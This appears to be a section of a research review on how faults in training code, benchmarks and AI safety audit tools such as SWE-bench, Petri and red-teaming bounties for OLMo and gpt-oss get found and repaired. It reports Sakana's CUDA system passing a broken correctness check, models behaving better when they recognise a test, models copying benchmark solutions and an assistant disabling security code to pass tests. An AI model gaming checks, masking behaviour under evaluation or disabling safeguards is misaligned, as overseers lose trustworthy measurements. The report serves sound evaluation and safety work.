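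*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examined 849 problems reported by users of the same three packages. Managing software versions and dependencies resolved 37% of them, and adjusting distributed features or communication settings resolved another 32%. Only about 10% required changes to code or logic. Maintainers of published training code can therefore expect many reports about installation and settings, and need a way to pick out the few that describe a wrong gradient.

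About a quarter of the issues that Ma and colleagues analysed stayed open for more than 67 days and drew more than six comments. These figures are a poor measure of how long repairs take, because the researchers left out issues linked to a change in the package's own code and maintainers sometimes close an issue when the discussion stops.

Both studies include only closed issues and measure time from the report. They would not count the more than a year that the DeepSpeed copying fault was in the code before anyone published it. Bugs that nobody noticed are missing, as they were from the PyTorch reports.

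### What automated comparison caught

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding silent faults by comparing two versions of a training program. The reference version trains a model small enough for one GPU, because simple single-GPU code is less likely to be wrong. The reference and the many-GPU version each run one training step from the same starting parameters and data, and the tool compares their internal values layer by layer.

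Even correct programs give slightly different results, because they round numbers and add them in different orders. To measure the normal difference, TTrace reruns the single-GPU version with its input changed by about the size of a rounding error. Normal differences were about that size throughout the model, whereas the faults that the researchers plotted caused differences around 100 times larger. TTrace can then give each layer the same fresh input in both versions, which stops an error in one layer from spreading and shows where it began.

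The outside researchers recreated 11 known silent bugs from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and TTrace detected all of them. They also tried many combinations of settings on the latest stable versions and found three new bugs in settings that NVIDIA's tests had not covered adequately. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time the paper appeared.

The usual method, comparing loss curves, is much slower. For one of the known bugs, the curves took 4,000 training steps to differ by 3%, which was 6 hours and 40 minutes on the test machine. TTrace found the same bug in 54 seconds. To use TTrace, Megatron-LM users need to add fewer than ten lines of code and a description of how the model is divided among the GPUs.

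TTrace detected all 11 known bugs, but somebody had already noticed each of them by other means, so the result does not show that it detects nearly everything. Because TTrace compares two programs, it also misses faults that both share. TrainCheck learns its rules from earlier training runs, so it does not need a second program, but it could treat a long-standing fault as normal if those runs had it too.

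*torchtest2* planted silent bugs in healthy models and counted which tools detected them. The developer of a training package could use the same method before release to measure how much its own tests miss, and include the faults described here among the planted bugs.

### Twitter's ranking code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of the code that chose posts for its "For You" feed. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted, incomplete", though he saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that publishing the code without the training data was misleading, because the feed depended on both.

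That criticism applies to the parts of the ranking that Twitter had trained on data, but outsiders found one important weakness from the code alone. According to CyberScoop, an Argentine developer reported on 1 April that a coordinated group could damage an account's reputation score "without recourse". The ranking code treated unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports as signs of low quality, so if enough users took these actions together, they could reduce an account's reach even if it had done nothing wrong.

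Two days later, MITRE's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities listed the weakness as *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). The entry describes the method as a way to deny service to the target that people used in March and April 2023. The code became public only on 31 March, so if those dates are correct, some people were probably using the method before they could read the code.

There is little evidence of actual attacks. Apart from the code, the entry cites only the developer's report, a blog post and several tweets. An assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added in 2025 lists exploitation as "none". The weakness may have been real but never exploited on a large scale.

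Twitter did not accept that there was a fault. Its position was that it had deliberately designed the system to let users mute, block and report accounts, and to let this affect the ranking. The CVE catalogue marked the entry as disputed on 2 June 2023, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2023-29218*).

This defends the use of blocks and reports in a ranking formula, which most people would accept and nobody had challenged. The developer's objection was that an organised group could use them against an innocent account, which then had no way to recover. Twitter could have kept the signals and still tried to detect coordination or provided an appeal. It had not published a statement of what the ranking was supposed to prevent, so outsiders had no agreed standard to cite against the company.

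Outsiders also had no reliable way to get a correction into the live service. On *the-algorithm*, the page for its published code, Twitter invited the public to suggest improvements, but said it was still working on tools to manage the suggestions and copy changes to its internal version. The published code also lacked the files needed to build the whole system, so outsiders could not easily test a proposed correction.

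In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published the code for a new ranking system. PPC Land (2026) reported that Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, and that the new system replaces the hand-written rules of 2023 with a model based on xAI's Grok. Replacing the rules doesn't by itself remove the weakness, because a trained model can also learn to lower the rank of accounts that many people block. It may also make the weakness harder to find by reading the code.

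### Time from introduction to repair

| Fault | Introduced | Noticed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging of group means in common training code | 2021 or earlier | 2021, and again in October 2024 | From October 2024 in Unsloth and Transformers |
| The same averaging in verl | Unknown | Publicly explained in October 2024 | November 2025 |
| The same averaging in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory | Unknown | Publicly explained in October 2024 | Not yet when Limozin and colleagues wrote in 2026 |
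| Missing gradients in DeepSpeed | September 2024 | Published in 2026 | By the time the 2026 paper appeared |
| Three new bugs that TTrace found in NVIDIA's software | Unknown | 2025 | Two of the three by the time the paper appeared |
| Coordinated suppression on Twitter | Before the release of 31 March 2023 | 1 April 2023 | Never accepted as a fault, though a new system replaced the rules by January 2026 |

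Somebody noticed the averaging fault in 2021, but the main repair came three years later, which counts against Torvalds's view that finding a problem is harder than understanding it. A small difference between two loss curves is easy to dismiss, especially when rounding error seems to explain it. Work on a repair moved quickly once Unsloth had isolated the cause and could show other maintainers which calculation to change.

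Even then, the fix reached other projects slowly. The maintainers of verl made the same correction about 13 months after the public explanation, and the researchers had to submit a fix to OpenRLHF themselves. A maintainer who corrects a fault in widely copied code could save other people a lot of time by searching for the same lines in related projects and reporting the fault there. Slow adoption of available fixes adds further delay.

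The Twitter weakness took only a day to find, probably because a reader could recognise the problem without running the code and the release had attracted a lot of attention. The other delays in the table are more relevant to training code, but they cover only faults that somebody eventually found. Researchers who trained a model with the DeepSpeed fault have to train it again, since installing the corrected software doesn't change a finished model.

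## Faults found in tests and auditing tools

Limozin and colleagues were able to show how much the DeepSpeed fault lowered performance by comparing faulty and corrected models on mathematics tests. A faulty test could have misled them, just as it can mislead a developer deciding whether to release a model or which safeguards it needs.

Faulty tests can make scores too low or too high. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of tasks. If the tests for 30% of the tasks reject every solution, a model that can solve 80% of the other tasks scores only 56% and gets no extra safeguards. If those tests instead accept every solution, a model that can solve only half of the other tasks scores 65%, and the company restricts it unnecessarily. For tests of good behaviour, leniency is more dangerous because it makes an unsafe model look safe.

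### How people screened SWE-bench

In 2023 researchers released SWE-bench, a public benchmark that asks a model to repair real bugs in 12 open source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the project's programmers repaired it, but sees none of the tests used for grading. These are the tests the programmers wrote for their own repair, plus older tests that check whether the model's changes broke anything else.

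Tests can reject a correct repair. The only problem described in one task was that a library ignored a setting called "copy", but the test required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge how well its models could work autonomously, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark made models look less capable than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 developers experienced in Python reviewed 1,699 of its tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

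Reviewers marked 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they checked as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests, with some overlap. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, and 500 of those became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from removing hard tasks. But the screening discarded some usable tasks. If the new benchmark's 500 tasks are typical of those that passed, the two scores imply that GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the discarded tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss to get a cleaner set.

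OpenAI, an outside user of the original benchmark, found faults in it and worked with its developers on a corrected version. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the problems.

### The February 2026 audit

Three reviewers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed many faults. The best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

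The audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the description, so a working repair with a different function name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One set of tests covered three bugs when the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven had other problems.

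OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are a common reason for failure, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share may be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution. Some may still accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures is poorly suited to find.

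OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model mentioned it in its reasoning, drawing on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash produced both from a task's ID alone.

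These examples show that contamination occurred but not how much it raised the scores. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which repairs were probably in a model's training data. They tested whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, then checked whether the repair was still in the project's code when the training data ended. Removing the tasks with these repairs cut the ten best submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. But the effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests newer models depend less on remembered repairs than OpenAI's examples might imply.

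The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to drop a test on which competitors look good. This is less of a concern because the tasks and tests are public, so anyone can check the flaws OpenAI reports, including whether the description mentions `get_annotation`.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It withdrew this advice in July. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

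This time an automated filter examined every public task, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and an OpenAI researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The 30% is therefore a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February, but it leaves out any faults that the filter missed.

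Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The top score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed, also suggests that models were passing broken tasks. If 30% of the benchmark is broken, only about 512 tasks are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. The tests for those tasks may have been weak, or the model may have guessed unstated requirements or found the answers somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

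OpenAI now favours tests that experts write specifically for evaluating models, and it has called for more of them to stay private. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check them for faults. A developer could publish a random sample of its private tasks and write new ones to replace the sample. If outsiders find faults in 15 of 50 published tasks, the developer has good reason to re-examine the ones it kept private.

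### Finding bad questions from models' answers

Reviews like OpenAI's take a lot of skilled labour. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues used the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide which questions experts should read first.

They start from the common practice of summarising a model's results as one average score. If that score captures everything relevant about a model's ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

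P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − zⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. More capable models then have a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. Apart from random variation, the correlation between two questions should never be negative.

Stronger models usually do better on a sound question, but a wrong answer key can reverse this pattern. Strong models are marked wrong for the correct answer, while some weaker models are marked right because they make the same mistake as the key. Suppose that 80 models answer two questions. Fifteen get both right, 10 get both wrong, 30 get only the first right and 25 get only the second right. If both questions are sound, the number of models that get both right times the number that get both wrong should be at least as large as the product of the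 other two counts. Here the first product is 150 and the second is 750, so at least one of the questions is worth checking. Comparing each question with all the others shows which one is inconsistent with the rest.

The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious from each to a reviewer, usually a specialist. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. These rates don't apply to whole benchmarks, because reviewers saw only the most suspicious questions.

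In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 bad questions that an earlier careful revision had missed. Some faults were in the grading software, which accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for one question.

AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, had a more worrying fault. One prompt asked for a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) as a character, to test whether the model would produce a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores. A developer could easily mistake this kind of misunderstanding for good behaviour.

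If a wrong answer key makes every model fail a question, the method may miss the fault because the question has no correlation with anything. The method can also flag a good question if it tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it requires each model's result on each question. A benchmark's maintainer can let outsiders run this kind of check by publishing those results along with the averages.

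### Sakana AI's faulty checker

A fault in a checker matters more when an AI system is searching for the highest score. In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which turned PyTorch code into CUDA kernels (small programs for Nvidia's GPUs) and kept improving them. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the original code.

Users on X tested Sakana's published kernels and could not reproduce the speedups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, noticed that Sakana's two benchmark runs gave wildly different results and thought this should have made the company stop and investigate.

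The system found a memory fault in the evaluation code that, in some cases, let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to the system marking its own homework. The system was searching for fast kernels, and a kernel that skips some of the work can be extremely fast.

Suppose one generated kernel in 1,000 exploits such a fault. A programmer who writes 20 kernels by hand will probably never produce one, but a system that generates 10,000 will produce about ten and will keep them if they appear to be the fastest. So measuring how often a fault occurs can badly understate its effect on an automated search.

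Sakana responded within days. In a statement preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, it thanked a user called @main_horse for testing the kernels and identifying the problem. It said it had strengthened its evaluation code and would revise its claims, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*. The record clearly links an outside report to a change in the test. Publishing the kernels made the report possible because outsiders could run them with their own checker.

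The correction may be incomplete. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana AI admitted the system might still cheat.

### How Petri audits a model

The tests described so far use fixed tasks. In Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, one AI model makes up the test as it goes along. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a short description of a situation and how to explore it. In one example, the user believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip.

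An auditor model reads the seed, then talks to the target model as the user, by default for up to 30 turns. It also invents whatever else the scene needs, such as files or web search results. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then picks out quotations from the transcript and scores the target's behaviour, for example for deception or flattery. The current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions.

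Both the auditor and judge models can make mistakes. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that early auditors asked leading questions or gave up too easily, and that judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even when instructed not to. Some judges may also have slightly favoured models from their own family. Anthropic advises users to compare models' scores rather than treat a score as a measure of how often a model misbehaves, because the average depends on which seeds the researcher runs.

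People outside Anthropic used Petri from the start. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a pre-release version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Researchers on the MATS training programme were also early users. *A multi agent extension for Petri* adapted it to test several AI agents together, which the original could not do.

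*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, from a MATS project, reports two faults in Petri 3.0's default behaviour. The auditor invents a new environment each time, so five repeats of a scenario are more like five different tests on the same topic. It also has to run the simulation and the audit at once, and it does both less well when the scene is complicated. In many of the apparent cases of sabotage, the auditor had pushed the target towards it.

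The project addressed this by writing a detailed plan of the files, tools and user before each audit, which made repeats much more alike. Neither version found clear sabotage in 80 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but each scenario had only five repeats. If a model sabotages its work in 5% of runs, five repeats have a 23% chance of showing it.

### When a model recognises the test

Models often recognise artificial tests, and a model that behaves better when it recognises one looks safer than it is. Petri is prone to this problem because the auditor invents the target's surroundings, which can be unconvincing. In one audit from the MATS project, the target's reasoning included "I'm in a mock environment!"

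Anthropic knew about the problem when it released Petri and warned that it complicated some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI later built its own software on top of Petri to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a UK AISI paper, reports that this version substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test.

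AISI also ran real tasks from its own staff through the simulation, and models could not reliably tell the simulated versions from the original work. They could still recognise the safety tests because the tasks looked like tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but a model that recognised the test might have behaved better because of it.

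Version 2.0 of Petri, from January 2026, added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many of the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the two changes together cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

This figure counts only cases in which the model mentioned the test. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that such counts are a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. As a side effect of the changes, some models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave were so well hidden that the models overlooked them. A researcher who saw only the lower score could wrongly conclude that the models had become safer.

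### Version 3.0 and the move to Meridian Labs

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes AI evaluation software. On 8 May, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer and the release of version 3.0.

The new version separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without the other. It also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a single behaviour in more depth. The most relevant addition for test recognition is Dish, an add-on that runs the target inside the software it would use in deployment, with its real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. Dish doesn't make the tasks more natural, so it can solve only part of the problem that AISI found.

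Users also have to switch on some protections. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter for unrealistic messages is off by default, so two laboratories that both report "Petri results" may have run quite different tests.

Anthropic said it moved Petri to a new maintainer so that people would see the results as neutral and credible. It had a conflict of interest because it used Petri to compare its own models with competitors'. In the launch comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The move makes it harder for Anthropic to adjust the test in its own favour, but many of the seeds and scoring rules still come from Anthropic, and outsiders should check those too.

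### Did outside reports change Petri?

AISI's work clearly influenced Petri. Version 2.0 adopted AISI's distinction between clues in the task and clues in the surroundings, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* names AISI's Red Team as a partner in building Dish. But AISI had worked with Anthropic since before the release, and its Red Team now helps to develop Petri, so this is better evidence that close collaboration helps than that reports from strangers do. Anthropic had also described the basic problem before AISI did.

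The public record does not show that a report from an unaffiliated user led to a particular fix. Meridian Labs lists many corrections in its release notes for Petri 3.0.0 to 3.0.9 but credits no outside reporter. One correction stopped audits from crashing when the judge refused to score a transcript. Petri now keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank. Judges may be more likely to refuse the most disturbing transcripts, so counting the blanks helps users decide whether to trust an average.

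Release notes often leave out who reported a bug, and some of these corrections may well have come from outside users. If Meridian Labs recorded the source of each correction, it could tell whether outside users had found faults in Petri that its partners missed.

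## Turning outside reports into installed fixes

Petri's release notes list many repairs but not the people who reported the faults, so outsiders can't trace a report from discovery to repair. Public testing events leave a better record. At one in August 2024, hackers spent two days looking for faults in an open language model while its developers judged their reports in the same room.

### The OLMo exercise

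*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. The model was OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and a separate safety classifier called WildGuard checked its inputs and outputs. The 495 participants filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had for bounties.

A flaw at the event meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so participants needed a statement of these to test against. The developers wrote a new model card (a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs) and deliberately made its claims too ambitious.

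One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer doesn't disprove this, since a model that meets the standard can still fail one time in 20. But if a participant writes 20 such questions and the model answers four of them, the claim is probably wrong, because a model with a true refusal rate of 95% would answer four or more only 1.6% of the time. The calculation fails if the participant tries 80 questions and reports the worst 20. The event's software prevented this by recording every prompt and answer.

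A participant from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the model card didn't mention legal advice. The participant asked OLMo to summarise laws that do not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" in food trucks, and it supplied a bill number and a summary. After finding eight prompts that usually produced invented laws, the participant filed a report with the success rate of each. The panel replied that the report was close to earning a larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts. The participant added 12 more, and the report won the prize for the best single submission.

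In response, the developers added a warning to the model card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person. McGregor and colleagues mention that other documentation, which participants hadn't received, already ruled out legal advice. The model could still invent laws, but the researchers expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports.

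### What overwhelmed the panel

The panel asked whether each reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. Answering these questions properly took about as much care as reviewing a short scientific paper. To save time, the panel began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they gave one example of a known weakness rather than evidence of a systematic fault.

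Many participants came from computer security, where a single working attack can earn a bounty. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and reserved its $500 bounties for systematic failures. It received so many single jailbreaks that it stopped paying the $50 by the end of the day.

McGregor and colleagues still recommend limited rewards for single examples. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the panel changed the rules. After talking with the panel several times, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350. This is only one person's experience, but a small early payment seems a cheap way to keep a capable tester interested.

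The panel also lacked some of the expertise it needed. According to CSET, the panel began requiring submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. This made reports easier to judge but discouraged people from testing languages that a developer's own tests often leave out. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use should consider prohibiting that use. This is reasonable for legal advice, but prohibiting people from using a model in Korean would be a poor solution.

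While reviewing reports, the panel found a fault in its own setup. When WildGuard flagged a message, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, although a fixed refusal would have been more reliable. Many reports reflected this choice, which participants couldn't see, as well as the behaviour of the two models. A report form should therefore record how the components were connected and which versions the tester used.

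### Eight steps from discovery to installation

The OLMo panel worked mostly on the first few steps in the table below. Maintainers can use the last column to find where their own process is failing.

| Step | Choice to make | Common failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which claims and uses to ask people to test | Everyone looks for the same familiar fault | Most reports fall into one category |
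| Submission | How much evidence to require | Reports lack settings, or the form is so long that people give up | Long exchanges about missing details, or faults that appear first on social media |
| Reproduction | How many times to repeat the test, and on which version | The maintainer tries once, sees a good answer and closes the report | Other people keep reporting the same fault |
| Severity | How to weigh harm, reach and ease of misuse | The maintainer has no written scale | Similar faults get very different ratings |
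| Repair | Whether to change the component, its settings or its documentation | A warning takes the place of a feasible repair | The list of known failures grows and nothing leaves it |
| Permanent test | Which examples to publish and which to hold back | Nobody adds a test | An old fault returns in a new version |
| Release | Whether to issue the repair alone or with other changes | The repair comes in a large update that breaks other software | Users ask for the repair in the old version |
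| Installation | Whom to notify and how long to support old versions | The maintainer stops work once the new version is out | Reports of the repaired fault keep arriving |

Reproducing a reported fault takes more attempts with a language model than with ordinary software because the same input can give different answers. If a fault appears in 20% of attempts, a maintainer who tries once will miss it 80% of the time. The maintainer needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

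A maintainer can adapt an existing severity scale. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of failures in AI coding assistants, uses five levels. The highest is for immediate, irreversible harm, such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. Next is severe harm that people can repair with a lot of work. Silent degradation is in the middle, as when an assistant got past failing tests by disabling security code. A middle rating is probably too low for a silent fault in a safety component, since the harm can accumulate for months before anyone notices.

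### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

A year after the OLMo event, OpenAI ran a larger contest with much bigger prizes. On 5 August 2025 it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The same day, it invited people to look for new faults in the smaller model through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five issues with a report that others could reproduce. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) lists the judging criteria as severity, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility. The topics included deception, sabotage, data leaks, misuse of tools, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing its task. Each team could have five members and submit one entry, and ten teams were to share the $500,000 prize fund equally, according to the news site Turkmenportal (2025).

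MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries. Even with full teams, only a little over half of the participants could have been on a team that submitted an entry. If each of 600 entries had contained five issues, the judges would have had 3,000 issues to assess in the 16-day judging period.

The successful entries covered several kinds of weakness. A top-20 team from MCML, a German machine-learning centre, studied safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and was one of the ten winners, highlighted faults in whole agent systems built on a model. Other entrants examined data leaks and what determines whose instructions the model follows.

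*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, reports that the contest ended with an online workshop where winners and runners-up presented their work. The judges honoured ndurner, who also had to correct a chart in the original entry. The chart used the wrong baseline, so a change in how often the model failed to refuse appeared to go in the opposite direction. The correction came with the exact prompts, code and random seeds. Maintainers should rerun a report's baseline as well as its striking examples, since an error in either can reverse the conclusion.

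Papers and a workshop help other researchers, but they do not fix gpt-oss-20b. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders but pointed out that it was unclear how the company would act on the findings or choose which risks to reduce. She also asked which faults OpenAI already knew about. This question is important because the novelty rule rewards only new faults, so entrants have little reason to check whether the old ones are still there.

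OpenAI was more open about advice on its own safety tests of the gpt-oss models. METR (2025) lists the outside reviewers' recommendations beside what OpenAI did about each. For example, reviewers asked how results on biology and cybersecurity questions changed when the model had more computing time to answer, and OpenAI supplied this for one evaluation. OpenAI's model card also lists the recommendations it adopted separately from those it did not. A maintainer could easily publish a similar list for flaw reports, with a reason for each refusal.

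### How much sifting a maintainer should expect

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 public reports from the GitHub pages of 13 code models and coding tools. Three language models voted on whether each report described a safety failure, which left 789 for people to read. Reviewers confirmed 547 of them, or 3.3% of the original reports, and rated 326 as high or critical. Many of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs or requested features.

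If reading a report takes five minutes, reading all 16,586 would take about 1,380 hours, and reading the 789 that the language models kept would take about 66. But the models may have rejected genuine failures. If 1% of the 15,797 reports they removed were genuine, the filter removed about 158 genuine failures. A maintainer who uses such a filter should read a random sample of the rejected reports. If none of 300 sampled reports is genuine, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of rejected reports that are genuine.

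*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a trained classifier to search about 2.2 million discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and found 312,868 that appeared to concern security. In a sample checked by hand, 13.3% were false positives. The researchers then analysed 753 genuine security discussions, which took about 304 hours. At that pace, one person would need more than 60 years to analyse all 312,868.

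Only 320 of the discussions, about 0.1%, mentioned a CVE number, so a maintainer who watches only the CVE catalogue will miss a lot of early discussion. The figure doesn't measure how often developers register vulnerabilities, because the researchers defined security broadly and several discussions can concern the same vulnerability. The most common problem in their sample was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability, which usually doesn't call for a CVE number.

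The sample also suggests that faults in models and data are harder to repair than faults in ordinary software. For systems and software, the researchers recorded 945 mentions of problems and 369 of solutions. For models, they recorded 164 problems and only 33 instances of the main solutions, which were safer prompts and content filters. For data, the figures were 77 and 6. A maintainer of a classifier should therefore plan for many valid reports of faults that can't be fixed quickly.

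### Limits on machine-written submissions

AI systems can now write plausible reports much faster than people can check them, and some maintainers who dealt with Anthropic's vulnerability reports asked the company to slow down. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI-assisted contributions, mostly from very popular open source projects. For code, 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage the use of AI, and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as testing the code and answering questions about it, and nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

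The researchers counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality machine-written work. The most common was closing proposed code changes with little or no review (91 cases), followed by banning users (39) and prohibiting fully autonomous agents (26). Some projects restrict new contributors, require approval before anyone submits a large change, or limit how many changes a person can have open at once. The PocketBase project temporarily accepted code changes only from existing collaborators, though anyone could still report a problem.

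Only 88 of the 281 policies cover reports of bugs or security problems, which is a significant gap for a developer who publishes a component mainly to get such reports. Of those that do, 44 permit AI assistance, 41 forbid it and three encourage it. Hora and colleagues recorded what the policies require but not whether they reduce the number of bad reports, so the most common measures may not work best.

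For flaw reports, asking for evidence makes more sense than banning AI. A ban would exclude a non-native speaker who used a language model to write up a real fault, but it would do little to stop someone who lies about using AI. Bitcoin's maintainers expect reporters to be able to describe the problem in their own words. The Vitest testing project labels apparently automated submissions and closes them after three days unless a person responds. Both rules require little from an honest reporter. Restrictions on newcomers are riskier, because the outsider with the most useful knowledge may have only one fault to report.

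### When a flaw affects several developers

An outsider who finds a fault in one component should normally tell its maintainer first. But if several companies have copied the code or trained similar classifiers, a report to one company may leave the others exposed. To warn them all, someone has to find the right address at each company, fill in different forms and answer the same questions many times.

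FLARE-AI, an open source tool released in July 2026, aims to send one flaw report to everyone who needs it. Its developers describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). They surveyed 12 existing systems and estimated that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. It then suggests developers, security coordinators and incident databases as recipients and produces a report that their software can read.

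At release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reporters had to download the finished report and send it to any other recipients themselves. A single form saves reporters some typing, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will answer. If ten developers receive a report and each assumes that another will investigate, nobody fixes the fault.

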